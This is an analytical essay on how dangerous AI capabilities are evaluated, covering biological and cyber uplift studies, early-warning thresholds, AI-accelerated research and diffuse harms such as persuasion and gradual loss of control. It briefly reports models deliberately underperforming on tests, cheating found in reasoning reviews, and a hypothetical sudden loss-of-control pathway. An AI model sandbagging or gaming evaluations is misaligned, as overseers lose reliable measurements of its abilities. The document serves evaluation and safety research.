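In their own test, Lukošiūtė and Swanda put 100 innocently worded technical questions to GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models answered at least 90% of them, with accuracy ranging from 33% to 55%. The researchers judged the risk to be moderate because the answers would speed up familiar techniques, but an attacker would need some knowledge to use them and could not run many more attacks at once. That was a reasonable judgement about those models. But the researchers had no data on how many attackers would benefit, so it was still an opinion, as are the links between scores and harm in SaferAI's risk models. They also acknowledge a good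 argument for testing widely anyway, which is that nobody can reliably predict which skill will matter next.

In biology, the doubts about scarcity come from the history of weapons programmes. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), a biodefence researcher, argued in *Barriers to Bioweapons* that collecting the right information and expertise does not guarantee a weapon. Her later article, *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, applies the argument to AI. One of her cases is a Soviet anthrax weapon, whose designers in Russia sent detailed protocols and samples to a factory in Kazakhstan. The factory still took five years to produce it. Its staff filled the gaps in their knowledge only when the designers came to work beside them, and adapting the process to local equipment and conditions then took three years of further experiments.

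Leading scientists had similar trouble. In *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, an interview on the Hear This Idea podcast, she describes a Soviet facility where top virologists spent about five years learning weapons work, even with experienced weapons scientists training them. American scientists told her they had needed about two decades.

She argues that much of this knowledge is held by teams that have worked together for years. No single member has all of it, and it is lost when the team breaks up. The way an organisation arranges its work can also help or hinder learning, and secret programmes usually arrange theirs to avoid detection, which makes learning harder. If she is right, a written virology test measures something the factory in Kazakhstan already had. The factory lacked people with practice at each stage and experience of fitting the stages together.

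Threat modelling itself can reveal these difficulties. Former weapons scientists from both countries first told Ben Ouagrham-Gormley that such weapons were easy to make. When she asked them to go through every stage in detail, they concluded it was much harder than they had thought.

The main weakness of the historical argument is that these programmes were manufacturing weapons for military use. Someone trying to start an epidemic might have fewer stages to complete, so the years that states needed may overstate how hard it would be for that person. The programmes also didn't have help from AI.

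Peppin, Reuel and colleagues reached a similarly sceptical conclusion from experiments in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024). They found four studies of whether language models helped people plan biological attacks. The first, with no more than 12 students, reported potential uplift but had no internet-only group for comparison. A RAND study with 45 participants and an OpenAI study with 100 both included such a group, and neither found a statistically significant difference. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3 without giving enough detail to judge it.

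Those results are out of date as evidence about current models, and even at the time they could not rule out a modest effect. Peppin and colleagues' other criticism has held up better. They found no study linking better access to information with success at the later stages of an attack, and they asked researchers to examine the whole chain.

### Can a model pass on practical skill?

A novice with a good model has an adviser who can respond to each failure, which the factory in Kazakhstan lacked at first. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that a user without the relevant background cannot tell when the advice is wrong. Even correct instructions do not give someone laboratory skills or the experience to adapt a protocol to local conditions. Experts can judge the advice better, but they still have to check it by experiment.

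In the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on the assumption that tacit knowledge is a barrier. They identify elements of success that a model can put into words by examining a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive, and past efforts to document how to produce viruses. Three models from 2024 gave them accurate guidance on reconstructing a live virus, and they conclude that models can already guide motivated users towards biological weapons.

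The Norwegian case shows that written instructions and persistence can sometimes be enough, but not how often, because people who try and fail attract less attention. Chemicals are also more predictable than living organisms, whose unpredictability Ben Ouagrham-Gormley considers a special difficulty of biological weapons. The conversations are evidence that the guidance was good, but not that a novice could follow it.

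Others think the barrier of tacit knowledge is already weakening. The podcaster Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with the biosecurity expert Richard Moulange, says the reassurance it provided has been crumbling since 2025, and cites the VCT. Safeguards on commercial models may not prevent this. According to Zhang, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025 scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on a test of biological tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. The best models on that test were within five points of estimated expert performance.

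*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026; not the Zhang who wrote the threat actor taxonomy) measured how much models help people with digital work. The researchers, mostly from Scale AI and SecureBio, recruited 57 novices. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, alternating between AI access and the internet alone. The other 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, worked on longer coding tasks, each with either AI access or the internet alone. They had up to 13 hours for some tasks.

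Zhang and colleagues found that AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, a roughly 3.4-fold increase. They report that AI made novices 4.16 times "more accurate", but that figure is an odds ratio (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On the VCT, novices scored 28% with AI and 5% without, while experts without AI scored 22%. Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores.

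The one benchmark without a gain was a long virology design task, on which novices scored 53% with AI and 58% without. The researchers think that this was because they had given both groups the key scientific paper. If so, some of the benefit elsewhere came from finding information faster, which a patient attacker could do without AI. (The researchers had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so this result is less reliable.)

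The study also gives some support to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's worry about bad advice. When participants with AI were completely certain of an answer, they were right only about 45% of the time. That was better than the 35% for participants without AI, but it would be a poor basis for months of laboratory work. On several benchmarks, the models also scored higher alone than novices did using them (49% versus 25% in molecular biology). Because many answers seem to have included model-written text, a correct answer does not show that the participant learned anything.

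The University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI-enabled biological threats* suggests that AI might not transform the risk but could still weaken tacit-knowledge barriers, especially as biotechnology becomes more automated and standardised. This seems plausible because automation would reduce the need for manual skill, which models are worst at teaching.

### What a better plan or protocol shows

In Anthropic's planning trial, participants with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the control group's participants, just under the 2.8 threshold for stronger safeguards. That threshold corresponds to a score of 70%, and Anthropic reports the result as 63% ± 13%, so the trial does not clearly place the model below the threshold. Participants with Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model, scored 42%.

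Every participant's plan contained critical failures, which shows a problem with judging plans by their average score. A plan with ten required steps, nine of them 90% right and one completely wrong, would score 81% on average and still fail. AI could therefore greatly raise the average score without producing a single plan that works. Anthropic has not published its grading rubric, so outsiders cannot tell how much a critical failure lowers the score. Ho and Berg also found that the company's higher threshold, for significant additional risk, was five times the control score, which would be an impossible 125%.

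The UK AI Security Institute's protocol study came closer to laboratory work. In it, novices with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol. CSIS points out that this is evidence about writing protocols, not about producing anything.

| Test | Result | What success stands for | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT, model alone | 48%; experts 22% | Knowing how to troubleshoot a problem that someone has described | Noticing the problem and fixing it by hand |
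| Planning trial | 63% with AI; 25% without | A plan that graders rate more highly | Whether the plan would work, and carrying it out |
| Protocol study | 4.7 times the odds | Written instructions that could work | Whether a novice could follow them |
| Scale AI and SecureBio study | About 17% with AI; 5% without | Correct answers and working code | All physical work |

All four results support the claim that models can supply written knowledge that novices lack, but none tests whether lacking that knowledge was what held the novices back.

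### How could a proxy be validated?

The most direct check is whether people who do well on the proxy task also do well at the real work, or at a harmless version of it. This is hard to check because AI can change what a good score means.

Suppose 200 novices without AI each write a protocol and then try the procedure in a laboratory. Forty write good protocols, and eight of those people succeed (20%). Of the other 160, eight succeed (5%). The written test seems to be useful for predicting success. Now suppose AI enables 120 of the 200 to write good protocols. If a good protocol still means a 20% chance of success, the number who succeed will rise from 16 to 28. But the 80 people whose protocols have improved may have no more practical skill than before. If their chance of success stays at 5%, the total will still be 16. A validation study therefore has to include people who got their protocols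 from AI.

Existing laboratory checks are more limited. The AI Security Institute and SecureBio have both tested some AI-written protocols this way, which can show that the instructions work, but the result also depends on who follows them. A stronger check would repeat the same novice trial with several models and see whether novices completed more of the work when using models with higher test scores. Ho and Berg add that even a laboratory trial could overstate uplift by providing equipment an attacker would lack, or understate it by ending too soon.

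A cheaper option is to rely on expert prediction, which researchers could test by showing biologists a model's test scores, asking them to predict the result of a laboratory trial, and then running the trial. Experts who predicted well could be trusted more to interpret the next model's scores. Without this check, expert estimates are another unvalidated proxy. The researchers who ran the 2025 laboratory trial had planned for about 40% of the AI group to succeed, but only 5% did.

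Where attacks are common, evaluators can compare tests with observed misuse. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched 13,873 observed actions to techniques in MITRE ATT&CK. About 69% of the accounts had used Claude to develop attack tools, mostly malware, and 65% to make files or code harder to detect. Only 6.5% had used it to move between machines inside a network.

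Attackers' heavy use of Claude for malware fits Google DeepMind's survey, which found that preparing malicious code was the most expensive stage of an attack. Two different kinds of evidence therefore suggest that tests of this skill measure something attackers want. The low figure for moving between machines is harder to interpret, because attackers may not have needed help, Claude may not have been good enough, or few attackers may have got that far.

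The data also suggest that the number of separate skills involved is a poor measure of danger. The number of techniques an account used had a correlation of only 0.27 with Anthropic's risk score, so it explained about 7% of the variation. The highest-scoring account, which belonged to a spying campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, used 30 techniques. Dozens of medium-risk accounts used about as many. This account stood out because Claude chained the stages together and made decisions along the way, and ATT&CK has no category for that. A set of tests with one task for each ATT&CK technique would not have measured this.

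However, Guru and colleagues' risk score adds together the actor's threat profile, the model's contribution and the observed or potential impact, rather than measuring successful attacks. Accounts that used Claude to move between machines scored about ten points higher than the rest, but the scoring seems to give heavy weight to such techniques, which may explain part of the difference. The sample also includes only people whom Anthropic caught and whose activity it could describe in detail, so it omits attackers who used other companies' models or ran their own.

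To validate a cyber benchmark properly, evaluators would have to use a new model's scores to predict which techniques attackers will use it for and how successfully, then compare those predictions with later cases. Anthropic's data could help check the predicted techniques. Between the two halves of the year, for example, use of Claude to find accounts on a compromised system rose by 8.9%, while use for phishing fell by 8.6%. Checking success would also require records from victims. Biological attacks are too rare to provide a comparable record, so evaluators have to validate biological benchmarks mostly through laboratory work.

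## Can easier tasks give warning before a dangerous ability arrives?

A test of a dangerous ability shows whether a model has that ability now. Safeguards can take months to build, so developers also want warning before a model gains it. For this they use precursor tasks, which a model should pass first. For example, a model will probably write ordinary programs before it can write complicated code with a hidden back door.

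In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describe the usual procedure for forecasting dangerous abilities. Developers work out how a future model could cause harm, identify abilities that would have to come first, and design proxy tasks for those abilities. If a model passes, they stop development or deployment until they have taken sufficient precautions. Barnett and Thiergart list seven assumptions behind such forecasts and argue that several of them cannot currently be justified.

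### Four ways to miss the warning

For a precursor to give warning, the dangerous ability has to depend on it. METR had argued that AI could substantially speed up AI development before it could do a researcher's whole job, and its later study of Anthropic supports this. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training, but estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. A company that treated full automation as the precursor would have had no warning of this acceleration.

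The precursor also has to appear early enough to give warning. Barnett and Thiergart point out that two abilities may arrive together if one improvement produces both, and that abilities may improve suddenly. On the simulated network Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run. An assessor who planned to start preparing when a model succeeded in one run out of ten would never have seen a model at that success rate.

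Testers can miss a precursor ability if they fail to draw out everything the model can do. In ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, models must solve unfamiliar interactive puzzles. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard setup and 100% with one adapted for OpenAI's models. If the warning threshold had been 80%, only the second setup would have triggered a warning.

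A model might also underperform on purpose, and testers can only partly check for this. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes using AI to review GPT-5's reasoning. The review exposed many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that deliberate underperformance was unlikely. Barnett and Thiergart consider the problem more manageable for human misuse, because developers can give testers more access than attackers will get, including access to versions without safety training. For an AI system that acts alone, testers have to get close to the limit of its ability, and it is unclear how they could show that they had done so.

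Finally, the response has to be finished before the dangerous ability arrives. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused parts of Astra's development in August after the model crossed a "critical" cybersecurity threshold. This suggests that the company's precautions were not ready when the model reached that level. A developer can gain time by pausing work on its own models, but it cannot stop its competitors or make a water company fix its software sooner.

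Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish and justify their assumptions, and to halt development if the justifications are inadequate. Given how they describe the evidence, this could halt a lot of work at once. A weaker rule would treat a model passing a precursor task as a reason to act, but would not accept a model failing one as proof of safety unless the developer had justified the assumptions. This would preserve much of the tests' value, but would also let developers continue when they cannot show that a warning would come in time.

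### How far ahead must the warning come?

A developer can calculate the minimum warning time as

warning time = time between tests + time to prepare

Suppose preparation takes six months and the developer tests its models every two months. If a model gains the precursor ability the day after a test, the developer would discover it two months later and finish preparing six months after that. The precursor therefore has to appear at least eight months before the dangerous ability. Testing every month would reduce this gap only to seven months. Building half of the safeguards in advance, so that preparation takes three months, would reduce it to five.

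Tests measure ability, so the developer also needs to know how fast ability is rising to estimate how much time is left. Suppose it rises by 12 points a year on some scale and becomes dangerous at 100. To give eight months' warning, the warning level should be 92. If progress doubles to 24 points a year, models will go from 92 to 100 in four months, and the warning level should have been 84.

A very low warning level would be safer, but at the original pace, a warning at 60 would come more than three years early. The developer might then restrict harmless models, or its staff might learn to ignore the warning.

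ARC-AGI-3 shows how quickly models can go from failing a test to mastering it. When the test appeared in March 2026, people could solve all of its environments, while leading models scored under 1%. Eight months later, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% with the adapted setup. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 79% with the standard setup. The rise took about as long as the minimum warning time in the example, so a warning set at 20%, for example, would almost certainly have come too late. Dangerous abilities may develop more slowly if they depend on laboratory work, but a developer should not assume a long gap just because current models fail badly.

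### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

The main thresholds in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) are Critical Capability Levels, the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm through the main pathways the company can foresee. Early-warning evaluations measure how close a model is to each level. The company also sets an alert threshold, which should flag a model that might reach the critical level before the next full assessment.

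When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google DeepMind judges how far the model is from the critical level and prepares a response plan, usually involving stronger security or safeguards. If the risk is acceptable and the critical level is distant, the company may change the alert threshold instead. Changing the threshold is a reasonable response to a false alarm, but it also lets a company under commercial pressure postpone action, so outsiders would need to know when and why it moved a threshold.

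Under the first version of the framework, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute (a measure of the resources that go into training) and every three months of fine-tuning. Under the current version, it fully assesses a new frontier model before its first public release, and again if a later version is materially more capable. It may test more often if progress makes the safety margin too small. This is more flexible than a fixed schedule, but outsiders cannot check the margin without knowing the interval between tests or the preparation time.

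Several successive models can also trigger the same alert. Google's model card, quoted in ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the cyber alert threshold but not the critical level. Gemini 3 Pro had done the same. The newer model had stronger cyber abilities and was presumably closer to the critical level, but the alert alone could not show how close.

One of Google DeepMind's critical levels for AI research is reached once people have used a model to accelerate AI progress substantially beyond historical rates. The company can use its own research progress as evidence because it does not expect outsiders to put much more effort into AI research than it does. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant acceleration of the research process as a whole, although AI is automating some parts. FutureSearch estimates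 a 31% chance that the company will report crossing a threshold for AI research by the end of 2027.

### How Anthropic outgrew its research tests

By February 2026, Anthropic's models had nearly reached the top of one set of AI research tests, leaving the company much less room to measure further progress. On another test, Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 0.61, just above the limit of 0.6, so Anthropic could no longer use that test to rule out the dangerous ability. Anthropic acknowledged that its methods were becoming saturated, and it based much of its argument that the risk was very low on a survey of 16 staff.

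METR considered the survey weak evidence because of the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one. Even 16 actual negative answers would leave a lot of doubt, because if 15% of staff disagreed, a random sample of 16 would include none of them about 7% of the time. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on evidence from after the model's release, including its own tests.

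In August, when rud.is reported that Anthropic's best task-based research tests had saturated, the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less certain in the private version of its risk report. Its central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one indicator in the private report implied a speedup of 1.97 times. Readers of the public version could not tell how close the estimate was to two.

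In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. These conclusions are compatible because a warning should come while the risk is still low.

On 10 November Anthropic disclosed in a securities filing that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which covers acceleration the company either observes or expects. Anthropic said it was relying on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought that models had already crossed the threshold. If they had crossed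 it by July, Anthropic took almost four months to declare it, nearly half of the eight-month margin in the earlier example.

METR also published a study of the acceleration. Its staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The table compares Anthropic's recent pace with its pace from March 2024 to October 2025, using METR's figures as Bot Mutiny reports them.

| Estimate | Pace relative to the earlier period |
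|---|---|
| Anthropic's general capability index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| The same index under other choices of analysis | 1.1–2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

Across the range of paces in METR's overall judgement, a gap that used to last eight months would last 2.7 to 6.2 months. Even at the slowest pace, a developer that needs six months to prepare would have almost no time left for testing.

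*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Outsiders cannot fully check these conclusions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers accelerate.

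### What could replace a saturated test?

Harder tasks are the most direct replacement, and a model's failure on them can again be informative. But they can take months to build and may not stay useful for long, as Zero Energy showed. METR has a similar problem with its own tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure. Evaluators therefore need to start building the next test well before models master the current one.

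Staff surveys are quicker and can cover work that no benchmark captures, but people may not know how long a task would have taken without AI, and greater speed does not always bring an equal gain in value. In a larger survey of AI users, METR (2026) asked about speed and value separately. Suppose someone uses AI to do in eight hours what would otherwise have taken 16, but six of those 16 hours would have gone on charts nobody needed. That person is working twice as fast but producing only 1.25 times as much useful work.

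Survey results also depend on how the questions are worded. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research asks Anthropic to disclose the questions in its productivity survey and how long staff spent answering them. A repeated survey with published questions could still show a change over time, even if the absolute figures were unreliable.

Developers can also extrapolate a trend. The time horizon that METR measures for AI models originally doubled about every seven months. *METR Time Horizons* puts the doubling time for more recent models at about 3.5 months, but warns that the change could reflect METR's choice of coding tasks. Going from four-hour tasks to 32-hour tasks takes three doublings, which is 21 months at the old rate and about 10.5 months at the new one. Extrapolation is harder for AI research, where the danger is that AI will speed up progress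 and break the trend, because a forecast that assumes steady progress will be most wrong when that starts to happen. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

Measuring the speed-up directly avoids some of these problems, provided that developers measure the right output. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Claude writes a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic adds to its main products and systems. But if a researcher spent half their time on other essential work that AI did not speed up, even instant coding could only double their output. Kwa, a METR researcher, has tried to infer research speed-up from Anthropic's code output, though some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions. One objection to this approach is that a team may test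 more ideas but still find good ones about as often as before.

METR's study of Anthropic is better evidence because it measured improvement in the models as well as activity inside the company. A measured speed-up cannot give early warning of acceleration, because the acceleration has already begun, but it is more useful as a precursor to full automation. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and research is plausibly close to full automation by the end of that year. This forecast could easily be wrong by many months. But a developer that took it seriously and needed eight months' warning would have to see the precursor by about November 2026 to be ready for AI-led research.

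## How can harms without a decisive step be tested for?

Precursor tasks can warn that a model is close to completing a decisive step towards harm, but some harms have no such step. A diffuse harm consists of many small effects that add up across people, institutions or time, with no single attacker or bottleneck. Chatbots could cause one by slightly shifting millions of people's political opinions, or by leaving many of their users emotionally dependent. Another example is gradual disempowerment, in which companies and governments hand over more and more work to AI systems until people have little influence over the results. An ordinary threat model needs an actor, a series of steps and a definition of success, and all three are hard to specify for these harms.

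| Harm | Actor | Steps | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation of opinion | A campaign, the chatbot's developer, or nobody, if the model simply has a slant | Millions of conversations, none of them necessary | Opinion moves by degrees, and people disagree about which shifts are harmful |
| Emotional dependence | Usually nobody who intends it, and the user chooses each conversation | Daily use over months | A user may feel better after every conversation and still be worse off after a year |
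| Gradual disempowerment | Thousands of organisations, each making a reasonable choice | One delegated task after another | Every task may go well while people lose the ability to overrule the system |

The arithmetic is different too. A single impossible step can stop an ordinary attack, but a diffuse harm is closer to a sum:

total harm = h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ

where each h is the effect of one conversation or one delegated task. If there are a million equal effects, preventing one of them reduces the total by a millionth. A developer therefore cannot rule out the harm by finding one thing the model is unable to do. Even the sum is a simplification, because the effects may reinforce each other or cancel out.

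### Sudden and gradual loss of control

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, describes each risk along seven dimensions and then maps a pathway from hazard to harm. He avoids the term "threat modeling" because it implies a threat actor, which some AI risks lack. His descriptions of two ways people could lose control of AI differ on most of the dimensions.

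| Dimension | Sudden loss of control | Gradual loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Intent: does anyone mean to cause the harm? | Variable | Unintentional |
| Competency: does the AI cause harm by succeeding or by failing? | By succeeding | Variable in the main text; by succeeding in the summary |
| Entity: do people or AI systems cause it? | AI | Variable |
| Polarity: one agent or many? | One | Many |
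| Linearity: a simple chain, or feedback and cascades? | Simple chain | Feedback and cascades |
| Reach: does it mainly affect those involved, or outsiders too? | Those involved | Those involved |
| Order: a direct effect or a knock-on effect? | Direct | Variable in the main text; direct in the summary |

The inconsistency about competency matters for testing. If the harm comes from AI systems doing their work well, a capability test at least measures the right thing, but if it comes from systems that fail after people have started to rely on them, a high score might even be reassuring. Chin's entry for reach is also debatable, since many people who lose their jobs or influence would have had no part in deciding to use AI.

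In Chin's example of sudden loss, a superintelligent AI makes biological weapons and drones and kills everyone. He places the main safeguards early, in decisions to halt development. In his gradual example, capable AI systems come into wide use and displace workers, who can then no longer afford to live. Stopping this early is difficult because the hazard is general capability, which is what customers want. A model's score on ordinary office work would measure both its usefulness and its contribution to the harm, so most of Chin's safeguards come later, in how society adopts AI and supports people who lose work.

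His historical comparison for gradual loss is the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading helped wipe almost $1 trillion off US share prices in minutes. Traders had taken years to automate, so the crash illustrates how slow adoption can create a hidden weakness. But prices recovered within half an hour, and gradual disempowerment worries people mainly because it might not be reversible, which the comparison doesn't address.

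### What one conversation does

When a harm has no decisive step to test, researchers can measure the average effect of one exposure, then estimate how many people will be exposed and how long the effect will last. They have done this most thoroughly for political persuasion.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults each talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The average condition moved agreement 9.4 points more than in a control group, and the researchers estimated that the best combination of model, prompt and training would move it by 15.9 points. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point. Telling the model to use facts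 and evidence increased persuasion much more, although the most persuasive models then made more false claims. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), models also out-persuaded elite competitive debaters, by 4.6 points. This advantage disappeared when the researchers limited a model to human typing speed and message length. When the researchers contacted participants again after five to ten months, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

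A change of opinion is a poor guide to what people will do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, found that a conversation with an AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points in the larger of two experiments. But the conditions' effects on attitudes were not significantly correlated with their effects on signatures (the correlations were 0.05 and 0.18). Arguing with facts was among the best of eight strategies for changing attitudes and the worst for getting signatures. Attitudes changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. An evaluator who measured only opinions could therefore misjudge which model is more dangerous.

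*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, separates harmful manipulation from persuasion in general. It defines manipulation as influence that deliberately gets around a person's ability to reason, for example through false urgency or appeals to guilt. The study tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India, who made choices about public policy, investments or health supplements. Some participants talked to a model instructed to use manipulative techniques, others talked to a model given only a hidden goal, and a control group read one-sided information cards.

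In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's responses contained a manipulative technique when it was instructed to use such techniques, compared with 8.8% when it was given only the goal. Yet the two versions changed policy views and behaviour about equally, so counting manipulative responses would not have predicted which version had more influence. The results also varied by subject and country. The model was most effective on investments and least effective on health, where the version given only the goal strengthened people's existing preferences less than the cards did.

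### From one conversation to ten million

Those cards represent something that a neutral control conversation leaves out, which is the influence people would have met anyway. If a conversation reaches N people, the number whose view is different because of it is roughly

N × (s − b) × r

where s is the share of people whom the conversation shifts, b is the share whom other media would have shifted the same way in its place, and r is the fraction of the effect that remains.

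Suppose a conversation reaches 10 million people and shifts 1% of them. The table assumes that about 40% of the effect remains after a month and one seventh after five to ten months, in line with the two follow-ups. It also assumes that the effects of other media fade at the same rate.

| What other media would have done | Immediately | After a month | After five to ten months |
|---|---|---|---|
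| Nothing | 100,000 people | 40,000 | 14,000 |
| Shifted 0.5% the same way | 50,000 | 20,000 | 7,000 |
| Shifted 0.5% the opposite way | 150,000 | 60,000 | 21,000 |

The same test result is therefore consistent with anything from 7,000 to 150,000 changed views. Timing can matter as much as persuasiveness. If 100,000 people in an electorate of 50 million switch sides on the day of the vote, the margin moves by 0.4 percentage points. If the conversations that persuade them happen a month earlier, it moves by about 0.16 points. Either shift could decide a very close election, and the outcome would stand even after the opinions had faded.

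Reach is usually the least certain of these numbers. In their study of debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues point out that exposure varies far more than persuasiveness, so exposure can matter more for mass persuasion. Participants in all the experiments described so far were paid to have the conversation.

### Eight weeks of ordinary use

A longer trial can measure reach and persuasiveness together. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) describes a trial in which 3,160 Americans spent four weeks getting used to a chatbot service built for the study. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally. The others had an ordinary chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

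| | Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a $1,500 monthly income, in percentage points | 1 (95% interval −1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

The stealth effect was about as small as that of campaign advertisements. One reason is that 40% of the stealth group never encountered the message, even though the researchers chose a subject that comes up easily and added features to encourage economic conversations. Another is that a passing mention persuades less than a sustained argument. Users whose earlier conversations offered the most openings received more than twice as many persuasive messages as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded.

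That last result is evidence against the common worry that small doses of diffuse harm build up. If a monthly conversation shifted 1% of people and 40% of the effect survived each month, the total shift would eventually reach about 1.7%. Velez and colleagues found no clear sign of such growth in their weekly surveys. However, eight weeks is short compared with years of use, and they changed only the chatbot's instructions. A company could also train a model to persuade and push a general political outlook instead of a single policy.

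The trial shows why a test should measure how many people persuasion reaches as well as how often it works. If open conversation shifts 21% of the people who have one, but only one user in 20 does, it changes about 105,000 views among 10 million users. Stealth persuasion that shifts 1% of all users changes about 100,000. A test of persuasiveness alone would rate open conversation as 21 times as dangerous.

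Emotional dependence needs similar trials, since Akbulut and colleagues say their study did not cover companionship or romance. Researchers could randomly give volunteers a warmer or a plainer version of a chatbot for several months, then measure how much time they spend with other people and how they cope without the chatbot. Simply comparing heavy users with light ones would be misleading because lonely people may use chatbots more.

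Randomising individuals works less well for gradual disempowerment. If AI changes how a whole profession hires or how a government consults the public, it also affects people who never use it, so a comparison of users with non-users may show no difference. Researchers would have to compare whole offices or towns that adopt AI at different times.

### Limits on totals

A developer who wants to act on such measurements needs a threshold for the total effect. Suppose it decides that its chatbot should cause no more than 50,000 changes of political opinion that last a month. If 40% of the effect remains after a month, the limit allows 125,000 initial changes. That is 1.25% of users for a service that reaches 10 million people, but only 0.125% for one that reaches 100 million. The same model could therefore be acceptable in a small product and unacceptable in a large one, and a fixed capability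 threshold cannot account for this difference.

Effects this small are hard to measure. On a question that divides opinion evenly, a simple trial needs about 39,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of one percentage point. Detecting an eighth of a point takes about 2.5 million per group. Measuring people's views beforehand reduces the number needed, but a developer could still exceed its limit without any affordable trial detecting it.

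Population monitoring can help detect harms that have no decisive step. Velez and colleagues suggest that outside auditors regularly put the same questions to chatbots and check whether the answers have become more political. These checks could expose a covert campaign without measuring its effect on opinion. They also cite Anthropic's figure that about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude in late September 2026 concerned elections or voting, which helps estimate reach.

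An agency could record how often its staff overrule an AI system's recommendations. A low rate might mean the system is good or nobody is checking, so the agency could insert recommendations it knows are wrong and count how many the staff catch. It could also practise working without the system for a day. These tests measure whether people can still take back control, which testing the model alone cannot establish.

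### Why Google added manipulation and OpenAI removed persuasion

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) removed persuasion from the dangerous capabilities it tracks. To qualify, a capability has to create a risk that is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI concluded that persuasion did not meet these criteria, and said that many of its problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". It planned to address persuasion by prohibiting political campaigning and lobbying with its products and by investigating misuse.

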